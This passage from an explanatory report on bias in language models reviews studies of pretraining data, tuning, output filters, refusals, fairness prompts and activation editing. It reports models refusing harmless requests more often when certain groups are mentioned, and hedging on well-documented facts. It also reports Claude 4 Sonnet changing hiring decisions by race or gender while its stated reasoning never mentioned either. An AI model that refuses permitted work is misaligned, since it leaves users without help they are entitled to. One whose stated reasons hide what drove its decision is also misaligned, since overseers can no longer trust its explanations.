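A different view is that developers should keep some abusive text in the training data and deal with its effects in tuning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose as an extreme source of toxic text. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, in response to prompts about 13 demographic groups.

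| Training text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The added text made the base model more toxic, but preference tuning then reduced its toxicity much further. Li and colleagues found evidence that models trained on more abuse represent toxicity more distinctly, which could make it easier to suppress. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which filtering out toxic text made a model worse at recognising it.

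In both experiments, abusive text made an untuned model worse. Trhlik and colleagues did not tune their models, and Li and colleagues measured toxicity rather than stereotypes, so neither measured stereotypes after tuning. A model can politely assume that every physicist is a man, so the 4chan result is not evidence about default assumptions. Both experiments also used models far smaller than current chatbots.

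### Adding text with the genders swapped

Developers can also change the balance by adding text, usually by copying each sentence that mentions a man or a woman and swapping the gender in the copy. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of changing "the guy programmed at his computer" to "the woman programmed at her computer". In the invented collection where "engineer" appears with "he" in 80 passages and with "she" in 5, adding swapped copies would produce 85 of each.

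Swapping also deals with differences in wording. If passages about women engineers mention their children, the copies will mention men's children equally often.

Trials of this method are rare because they usually require training a model from scratch. Trhlik and colleagues reduced the computing time by using small models, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor instead of more than 500. In their original text, male words were twice as common as female ones. Adding swapped copies made the text 59% longer and clearly reduced the bias, and the result held when they repeated the training from different random starting points. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly but eventually almost caught up. Adding unswapped duplicates of random sentences reduced the bias only slightly.

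The researchers also had a language model rewrite the text, swapping references to gender and race at random. This reduced the bias more than the copies did and slightly improved the language scores, perhaps because the rewriting also tidied up badly written sentences.

These models fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the trials measured only their preferences between stereotyped and other wording. Such scores also depend on which test is used. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found weaknesses in the data and scoring of two of the best-known tests of gender stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues averaged two tests to get a broader picture. They recommend confirming promising methods on larger models.

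Swapping gendered words has a more basic limit when the text concerns real people. It can teach a model that a physicist may be a woman, but it can't supply a real woman physicist's name. Swapping the words in a report of the men's Olympic rowing final would produce a report of the women's final with the wrong medallists. To answer questions about women scientists and athletes correctly, a model needs accurate text about them, which someone has to write or find.

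## What tuning changes after pretraining

Developers rely heavily on tuning to make a chatbot's answers fairer. Studies that compare a model before and after tuning reach different conclusions about how well this works, partly because they measure different things. Some measure which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability, while others look at the stories it writes or at whether it answers users named Melissa and Anthony differently.

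### How early stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models, from before training to the end of tuning. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The table tracks the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters.

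| Stage | All pairs | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.5% of the way through pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% |
| 6.8% of the way through | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| After DPO | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% |
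| Final chatbot | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

Mid-training is a short continuation of pretraining, here on 51 billion tokens after the first 4 trillion. The final chatbot was also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Almost nine-tenths of the rise in the bias score during pretraining came in the first 6.8% of training, and nearly two-thirds came in the first 0.5%. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia also picked up most of their bias early. Tuning then left the overall score unchanged. Between mid-training and the final chatbot, the race score fell by 3.7 points and the gender score rose by 3.4, but these changes amount to only 19 and 11 sentence pairs.

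The change in the score is more informative than its level. Before training, the model had learned nothing about any group, yet it scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion, probably because the paired sentences differ in length and wording. A score of 50% therefore doesn't reliably indicate neutrality. The religion score rose to 43% during pretraining, which is still below 50% but indicates much more stereotyping than at the start.

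The model learned stereotypes at about the same time as it learned to use language. Across 40 checkpoints from pretraining, the bias score correlated at 0.90 with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. A comparison of individual sentence pairs is more informative. It linked the model's preferences to word associations in its training text, measured with pointwise mutual information. The link was statistically significant by step 2,000 of about 1.9 million and persisted through tuning.

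Yahia and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters even after tuning. Their main results therefore concern the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, not the answers it gives users.

### Ten random starts and 25 data recipes

If models learn most of their bias so early, the choice of pretraining text might matter more than tuning. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens from a different mixture of text. Some mixtures left out a source such as Reddit or computer code, and others applied a stricter quality filter or combined two collections.

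All 25 models preferred the stereotyped sentences more than half the time, with scores from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on a similar test, StereoSet. Few changes had a consistent effect. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. One quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points on another.

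Chance could explain many of these differences, because the comparison of recipes included only one training run for each. The researchers also tested ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 1.2 points across the ten copies and 1.8 points across the 25 recipes. The models differ in size, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that scores varied only a little more when the text changed than when the training was repeated.

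The clearest exception is a strict filter for educational text. A model trained on an unfiltered collection scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 55.4% when the filter kept the most educational 10% of the text and 52.0% when it kept 3%. On StereoSet, though, the strictest version lowered the score by only two points, which is within the margin of error. Such filters can also leave almost no African American English in the training text, as in FineWeb-Edu.

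### Swapping activations between base and tuned models

A chatbot might give fairer answers while still representing groups in the same way internally. To test this, Yahia and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which copies a model's internal numbers from one run into another. They did this with small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using sentences about gender, race and professions:

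1. Run the model normally on a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, such as the pair that calls people in Italy "lazy" or "diligent". Save the activations and record how strongly the model prefers the stereotype.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the group word ("Italy"), which weakens the preference.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the saved activations at one word and one layer.
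4. Measure how much of the lost preference returns.

The last step uses this formula:

share restored = (restored preference − noisy preference) ÷ (normal preference − noisy preference)

In the OLMo 2 base model, the gender preference was normally 0.241, and noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activations in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering about 70% of the drop (0.067 of 0.096).

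The researchers then inserted saved activations from the base model into the tuned one, and vice versa. If tuning had changed how the model represents a group, activations from the other model should have restored less of the preference than the model's own. In the first layer, the share restored never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern across layers was also similar before and after tuning.

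Tuning didn't reliably weaken the preferences either. The table shows how much each one changed.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of the nine changes were large enough to rule out chance: both OLMo 2 increases and the Qwen2.5 increase for professions.

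These results are good evidence that ordinary tuning leaves many associations in place, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The swap itself is a less demanding test than it may seem. Tuning had hardly changed the models' parameters, and activations in the first layer depend on only a few of them, so the two versions were bound to be similar there. Later layers could use the same representation differently. (Sun and colleagues did find that tuning changed how Llama 3 represented "black" and "white", but they studied ambiguous uses of those words.)

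The noise also removed only about 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference. Some of the rest may reflect something other than gender, such as the stereotyped word being more common than the alternative.

Yahia and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that developers need to act during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. They didn't test tuning designed to remove stereotypes, and none of their 25 recipes dependably removed them before tuning. A model can also assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence without writing one for a user.

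### More women in OLMo 3's stories

Tuning had a much larger effect on what a model writes. Gadhia and colleagues had four stages of OLMo 3 write 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The stages were the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final step, reinforcement learning. Half of the requests stated the worker's gender, and the other half told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

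For the stories with no stated gender, another language model classified the worker as a man or a woman. Its classifications matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the other stories. The researchers left out stories in which it identified no gender and compared the odds of a female character in the rest. These odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so they equal 1 when half the characters are women. An odds ratio is the odds at one stage divided by the odds at another.

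The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were women, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the odds from 1 to 3.14 and the share from 50% to about 76% (3.14 ÷ 4.14). The same ratio would change the share less if it started near 0% or 100%.

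| Women in the base model's stories | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Most of the shift came with supervised fine-tuning. The later increases are less certain because the margins of error for the three ratios overlap heavily. Some of the first increase may come from a change in wording, since the base model was given a text to continue, ending in words such as "The engineer is", whereas the tuned models were given instructions. The three tuned stages had identical requests, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 between them.

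A character's gender depended far more on occupation than on the training stage. If half the artists in a set of stories were women, the study's odds ratios would imply that women were 89% of secretaries, 46% of scientists, 19% of engineers and fewer than 1% of carpenters. Giving a character a university education doubled the odds that the character was a woman.

The calculation behind these figures assumes that tuning multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it can't show that the ranking of occupations stayed the same. But the results for individual occupations show that the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character. Tuning therefore added female characters without removing the stereotype of a "man's job", as it had in the older OLMo-7B.

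Except in those jobs, the models overrepresented women relative to their share of the American workforce, and the gap grew with each stage. Whether this is an improvement depends on the standard. The shift takes the stories further from the actual workforce and, in occupations where the stories were already evenly split, further from equality.

### Stories about women became more alike

Among stories with a stated gender, tuning reversed which gender's stories varied more, a change that counting women would miss. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied among stories written from the same request. In the base model, stories about women varied more than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Tuning made the men's stories much more varied but had little effect on the women's. After each tuning stage, the women's stories varied less than the men's, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard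 deviations.

Less variety can be a sign of stereotyping, because the model is describing members of a group as more alike. But the measure doesn't show what the stories had in common, and the difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

Tuning also made the stories less positive about their characters, though less so for women. One possible reason is that the tuned models wrote more about the challenges mentioned in the request, but the study didn't test this.

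### Why the tuning data doesn't explain the shift

The fine-tuning examples contain slightly more female words than male ones, with odds of 1.08, but the odds of a female character more than doubled. Even this small surplus could be an overcount, because the list of female words includes some with other meanings, such as "miss". The examples mostly portrayed the 15 occupations as men's jobs, so a model that copied that portrayal would have written about fewer women.

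This rules out a simple explanation based on word counts, but the training data could still be the cause. Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender of workers in users' requests, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce the answers. If the answers portrayed more women than the requests, the labels would not show it. A few examples about fictional characters could also have influenced the stories more than millions of words about other subjects. The researchers didn't examine the DPO data. A direct test would be to remove or rebalance certain examples, tune the model again and see whether its characters change.

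### Preference tuning and dialect

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) asked whether preference tuning reduces bias against African Americans. They tuned one base model themselves, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whereas the earlier dialect experiments had compared finished products. They used three methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in one step, and RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model scores several answers to each request. All three methods used a collection of preferences from Anthropic about which answers are more helpful or less harmful.

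To measure covert bias, the researchers used the method of Hofmann and colleagues, with the same message in two dialects. For each trait:

association = average of log(probability after African American English ÷ probability after Standard American English)

A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference, and a positive score means that the model links the trait more strongly with African American English.

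The base model linked African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. None of the three tuning methods changed this pattern much, though ORPO changed it somewhat more than the other two. DPO raised the covert scores by 0.175 on average, but the scores for nearly all the traits rose by a similar amount, so the model still linked the dialect with the same traits.

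The overt associations changed more, by amounts that varied by trait. But even after tuning, the five traits the model linked most strongly with African Americans were unfavourable on average.

Barnhart and colleagues also tuned for three times as long, switched to two other sets of preferences, and repeated the DPO test on a Mistral model. The covert pattern remained in each case. They then had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 preference examples into African American English. Training on the translations made the model link most traits more strongly with the dialect but did not remove the overall pattern.

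Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made both kinds of association harder to change. The average change in the overt scores shrank from −0.365 to −0.032. The researchers say that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. Another explanation is that a base model has to change a great deal to start answering requests, and its associations shift in the process, while a model that already answers requests needs less adjustment. Either way, the smaller change is more relevant to most chatbots, since companies usually do supervised fine-tuning first.

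Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 3 had much more tuning than the researchers had the resources to do. Its covert scores varied less with how favourable the trait was, but almost all of them were below zero, so it linked good and bad traits alike with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. It could also mean that the model gave every trait a lower probability as the next word after a message in an unfamiliar dialect, in which case Meta's tuning did weaken the stereotypes.

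The experiment shows that ordinary preference data does little to reduce covert bias, but it doesn't rule out preference tuning as a way to reduce it. The examples weren't about dialect, so they did little to train the model to judge speakers differently. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training the whole model on examples that reward equal treatment of both dialects would be a fairer test of what tuning can do.

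### Users' names in real chats

OpenAI found a much larger improvement when it studied how ChatGPT treats its users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) tested six of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They took the first messages of real chats and sent them again with different user names stored in the chatbot's memory. Their analysis covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or fixing computer code.

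When asked for "5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time if the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time if the user was called Ashley. The rest of the time, it suggested projects in early childhood education.

To score millions of answers, the researchers had GPT-4o compare them in pairs. It saw one answer to a woman's name and one to a man's, without knowing which was which. It then judged whether giving one answer to women and the other to men would be a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary at random, some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

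score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose Ashley gets engineering projects half the time, and GPT-4o counts every education and engineering pair as a stereotype. Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering in 47.5% of pairs (0.5 × 0.95), and the reverse happens in 2.5% (0.5 × 0.05). The score is the difference, 45%.

GPT-4o mini's average gender bias score was a fraction of 1% in every subject area, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of its answers by gender or race. Scores were highest for open-ended writing, especially stories, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of the six models.

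For four of the models, the researchers also tested a version from before reinforcement learning. They used 18 tasks, chosen partly because they showed bias, and a random sample of chats. Scores fell on every task. Across all four models, the final score was about 0.21 times the earlier one, so a task that scored 2% before reinforcement learning would typically score about 0.4% afterwards. The reduction was smallest for GPT-4 Turbo, at roughly 60%, and largest for GPT-4o mini, at about 90%.

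The researchers note that other safety measures added after supervised fine-tuning may have contributed. Reinforcement learning may also have reduced the scores partly by making the answers more accurate, which leaves less room for guesses based on the user's name. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants, and told a user named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

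Unlike the tests on OLMo and Llama, this measure counts only differences between the answers that different users get. The score would be 0 if ChatGPT gave Melissa and Anthony the same all-male list of physicists, or if both asked about "the football" and got only the men's results. CrowS-Pairs, by contrast, can detect a stereotype that never affects an answer. Reinforcement learning could therefore greatly reduce unequal treatment of users while leaving the model's associations and default assumptions largely unchanged.

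The gender scores are a fairly reliable measure of what people would consider a harmful stereotype. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, and the correlation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost as high. Correlations for race were lower, ranging from 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and White names to 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning covered only gender.

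The study used the same messages under every name, so it also can't detect bias that depends on how people write. A user who writes in African American English might get worse help even if the name makes no difference. In another test, the stereotype scores were lower when the user's profile said "I'm a woman" than when it contained only a woman's name. This fits the pattern that tuning works best when the group is obvious.

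### System cards from 2026

All the models in OpenAI's study date from 2024 or earlier. Companies publish results for newer models in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that both models performed much like its earlier ones on requests related to bias and integrity, and seldom refused harmless ones. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.

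These comparisons suggest that bias did not get noticeably worse between releases. They don't show how much tuning reduced it, which would require giving the same test to each model before tuning. The hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran offers some outside support. It included Claude Sonnet 5 and found no detectable racial or gender gap on average across its five models.

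## Output filters, refusals, prompts and steering

A company can change what users see from a trained model without retraining the whole model. It can block some answers, add instructions to every request, or alter the model's internal numbers while it runs. Each method works on only some kinds of bias.

### Judging one answer at a time

An output filter is often a separate model that estimates how likely each answer is to be harmful before the user sees it. If the estimate is too high, the software blocks the answer. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) explains that Google's Gemini sorts this probability into four levels, from negligible to high, and lets developers choose which levels to block. Separate filters are flexible, but research it cites found them costly to run and not very effective.

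Filtering answers one at a time works for slurs and insults, because the evidence is in the answer itself, but not for default assumptions. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about a surgeon, and the surgeon is a man in 95 of them. Each story is harmless, so all 100 pass. The skew appears only when the stories are compared, which the filter doesn't do, and a user who asked for one story can't notice it either.

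A stricter filter wouldn't solve the problem. If it blocked every story about a male surgeon, all the surgeons would be women. If 95 of every 100 stories were about men, the filter would have to block 90 of those at random to produce an even split, so the chatbot would have to write ten stories for every one it delivered. The developers would also have to choose between an even split and the actual share of women among surgeons.

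Output filters that look for abuse also miss disparities. A salary offer to a woman looks reasonable until someone compares it with the offer to a man with the same record. A polite, accurate answer that gives only the men's Olympic results also looks reasonable, unless the filter has a record of the women's event. A single list of 100 physicists contains enough names to show a disparity, but these filters don't count them.

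Filters can also block harmless text. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites several studies in which toxicity classifiers treated words for racial or religious groups as signs of abuse because their training examples were skewed. Such a filter could block a harmless answer about Jewish history and still let through all the surgeon stories.

### Which groups models protect

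A tuned model can also decline a request itself, and users often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Khorramrouz and Levy tested whether refusals depend on the group a request attacks. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as one for an essay on why members of the group shouldn't have important roles in technology firms. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024.

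The models refused more often when the target was from a historically marginalised group. Among religions, they refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. In every model, Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Two of the three models refused more often for transgender targets than for other men and women, but the third, GPT-4o, showed no significant difference by gender.

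The researchers ran Gemini once with its adjustable filter off and once with the filter blocking only answers with a high probability of harm. Gemini refused often for the same nationalities both times, so that filter can't be the main cause of the uneven refusal rates.

Unequal refusals aren't always a mistake, since the same insult can do more harm to one group than to another. For example, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that calling a Muslim person a "terrorist" may do more harm than calling a girl one. But this is a weak defence of a model that agrees to argue that Canadians are unfit for good jobs, because the model could refuse that request too.

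Models also refuse harmless requests more often when those requests mention certain groups. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 downloadable models, most of them small and none among the leading chatbots of 2026. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one collection, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A similar Llama model answered a message from someone proud to be Jewish by declining to say anything that might seem discriminatory.

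Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model is safe. The Indian model Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests on one test and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the others. A small Qwen2.5 model did each less than 1% of the time. The figures for harmful answers are less certain than those for refusals, because the two language models that classified the answers disagreed more often about harm.

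### Refusals and the user's identity

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested whether refusals depend on who is asking. The Harvard University researchers sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5 in June 2024. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, such as "Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan". The user then asked for restricted information or for an argument in favour of a political position. GPT-4o classified the replies and counted a change of subject as a refusal.

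Political identity had a large effect on political requests.

| Position the user asked for | Refusals to conservative users | Refusals to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

These rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and answered for others. The comparison between users is more informative. GPT-3.5 complied much more often with requests to argue for a position that matched the user's politics.

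GPT-3.5 refused women's requests for restricted information more often than men's, and refused Asian Americans more often than other groups on every kind of request. It also seemed to infer politics from identity, since its pattern of refusals for Black users was closer to that for liberals, and its pattern for White users was closer to that for conservatives.

GPT-3.5's refusal rate also varied with the American football team a user supported. Los Angeles Chargers fans got the most refusals on all three kinds of request. GPT-3.5 refused them more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5% for restricted information, 7% for conservative positions and 10% for liberal ones. Fans of teams with more conservative supporters tended to get refusals more like those of openly conservative users, with a correlation of 0.42.

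The Chargers result is weak evidence that the team itself caused the refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote only five biographies for each identity, and some other detail in them could have been the cause. Results for two sets of biographies for the same racial group could differ significantly on requests for restricted information. The women's biographies also mentioned gender explicitly, while the men's did not. The political results are firmer because the gaps are much larger and different sets of biographies for the same racial group gave similar results.

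GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and a later study suggests that such effects depend heavily on the model. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 downloadable models from 2023 and 2024. They asked, for example, how offensive a Black person or a Muslim person would find a text, using 15 identities in all. (The identity therefore belonged to a person the model had to imagine, and not to the user.)

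On this task, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters refused 87% of requests, while one of the Llama 3.2 models refused 0.1%. The refusal rate fell from 17% to zero between two generations of a larger Qwen model. It rose in Google's Gemma family, from 0.2% in a mid-sized first-generation model to 13% in a mid-sized Gemma 2. Overall, the choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task and then the identity.

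In the two more sensitive tasks, which involved guessing how someone would rate offensiveness or politeness, models refused an average of 14.7% of the time for a Black person and 12.3% for a White person, but only about 4.5% for a man or a woman. The similar rates for Black and White people suggest that the models were reacting mainly to the mention of race. The researchers count all these refusals as errors, though a model might reasonably decline to guess how "a Black person" would rate an insult, because Black people don't all agree.

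### "What is a woman?"

A refusal can hide a model's associations without changing them. Hafner (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute writes in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones "refuse to give any answer at all". Hafner argues that such fixes are superficial, but the remark about refusals is an observation in a blog post, made without naming the chatbots or saying how often they refused.

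The study behind the post, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), instead measured how likely 16 models were to complete sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" with endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". All the models tended to link male sex characteristics with "a man" and female ones with "a woman", and larger models did so more strongly. Some gave "genderqueer" or "two-spirit" a lower probability than unrelated nouns such as "windscreen".

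The researchers also compared the probabilities of 110 illnesses after different openings. When the opening described a person as transgender or nonbinary instead of as a man, the models put more probability on mental illnesses and less on physical ones. A medical chatbot with the same association might mistake a transgender patient's physical illness for a mental one, but the study did not test medical advice.

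The 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and some, such as GPT-2, are much older. They were base models, without the tuning that teaches a chatbot to refuse. The study therefore shows what models learn from text, but not what remains after tuning or filtering. Yahia and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, and their results are better evidence for Hafner's argument, at least in small models.

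### Avoiding true statements

Refusals can also suppress facts about discrimination and disadvantage. Zhu (2026), in *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, found that ChatGPT-3.5 inconsistently hedged or refused general statements about social groups, including well-documented ones such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night". The model is old, and a case study of one chatbot can't show how common the problem is now.

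A filter can easily mistake a fact about disadvantage for a stereotype because the two can look much alike. "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" could appear in a report on exploitation or in an insult. A filter that blocked both would prevent some prejudice but also make it harder for users to learn about unfair treatment. Zhu recommends that chatbots make such statements but explain how far they apply.

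Wang and colleagues argue that most tests of bias reward a model for treating groups identically, even though the right answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, American law subjects only men to the military draft. Their 16,000 questions test whether models recognise such differences. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at answering these questions. A chatbot that has learned never to distinguish between men and women will also struggle with questions about men's and women's sport.

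### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is an instruction that a company can add to every request without the user seeing it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites two 2023 studies in which such instructions greatly reduced bias in simple tests. In one, Tamkin and colleagues told the model that it was "really important" that race, gender and age should not influence the decision.

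Later tests have had mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026) examined financial guidance for people in India, including salary estimates, with and without the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The instruction usually reduced the differences between groups. The effect was modest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 because both started with relatively little bias. For the Chinese model GLM 5.1, the instruction increased the differences, including on requests in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

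*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had four small models assess versions of real mortgage applications that differed in the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Three instructions against bias did not consistently reduce the disparities, and in several cases increased them.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Without an instruction, the models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. One instruction raised this number to 35 and another to 29. An applicant can do little with this reason, and it makes unequal treatment harder to detect.

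Telling a model to ignore demographics doesn't guarantee that it will. Llama 3.1 showed no disparity in how often it cited credit history until the researchers told it to disregard the neighbourhood's demographics. It then cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and group. For Asian neighbourhoods in Illinois, for example, it cited credit history 56.8% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the same applications in the comparison neighbourhoods.

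Asking for a particular mix of people also has drawbacks. For example, requests for balanced lists of physicists produced more names that matched no real author. In the Stanford name audit, adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as a bicycle's market value, usually removed the gap between groups, even though the prompt didn't mention fairness. But no such number exists for many decisions, such as whom to interview.

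### The risk of overcorrection

An instruction to protect women and minorities can add to a bias that already favours them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (early 2026) tested six models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three kinds of decision. It detected 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. The study suggests overcorrection in tuning as a cause but, like the earlier hiring audits, did not test it.

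The wording of a job advertisement can have a similar effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones when the advertisement used inclusive language. The largest gap was 2.03 points, for Gemma 3. When the language hinted at exclusion, such as by emphasizing cultural fit, Mistral's model scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones.

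People disagree about whether a preference for disadvantaged groups is a bias or a correction. Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring system should not favour either group. Under American employment law, an employer could face complaints about a preference in either direction. A company that measures only discrimination against women and minorities would miss any preference in their favour.

### When realistic details undo the instructions

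Karvonen and Marks tested instructions against bias in conditions closer to real recruitment. They took résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt in the main experiments included one of four such instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles.

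With little other information, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a real company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small chose Black candidates for interview 11 percentage points more often than White ones, up from 2 points before. With details about Meta, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any bias these details produced favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

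The researchers removed the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same. They did not find another explanation. The instructions may have contributed, but the main experiments always included one, so the results can't show how large the gaps would have been without an instruction.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

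The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision about a résumé when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. An output filter or a recruiter checking the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

Removing names from résumés wouldn't fully solve the problem. The researchers took the names off and added membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Models given details about Meta favoured the candidates from the Black colleges.

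### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations with a method called affine concept editing, which moves the internal numbers for race and gender to a neutral midpoint. It requires access to a model's internals, so they could use it only on the four downloadable models. At each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
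2. Subtract one average from the other, and adjust for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction (u) that separates the two groups.
3. Find the midpoint (b) between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move the activations for every word to the midpoint.

If v is the original set of activations and v · u is its position along the direction, the last step is:

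edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the average position along the race direction is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. If a word in one résumé is at 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 and moves it to 4. A word at 2.5 in another résumé also moves to 4. The two words then have the same value along that direction, and the rest of the information about the candidates is unchanged.

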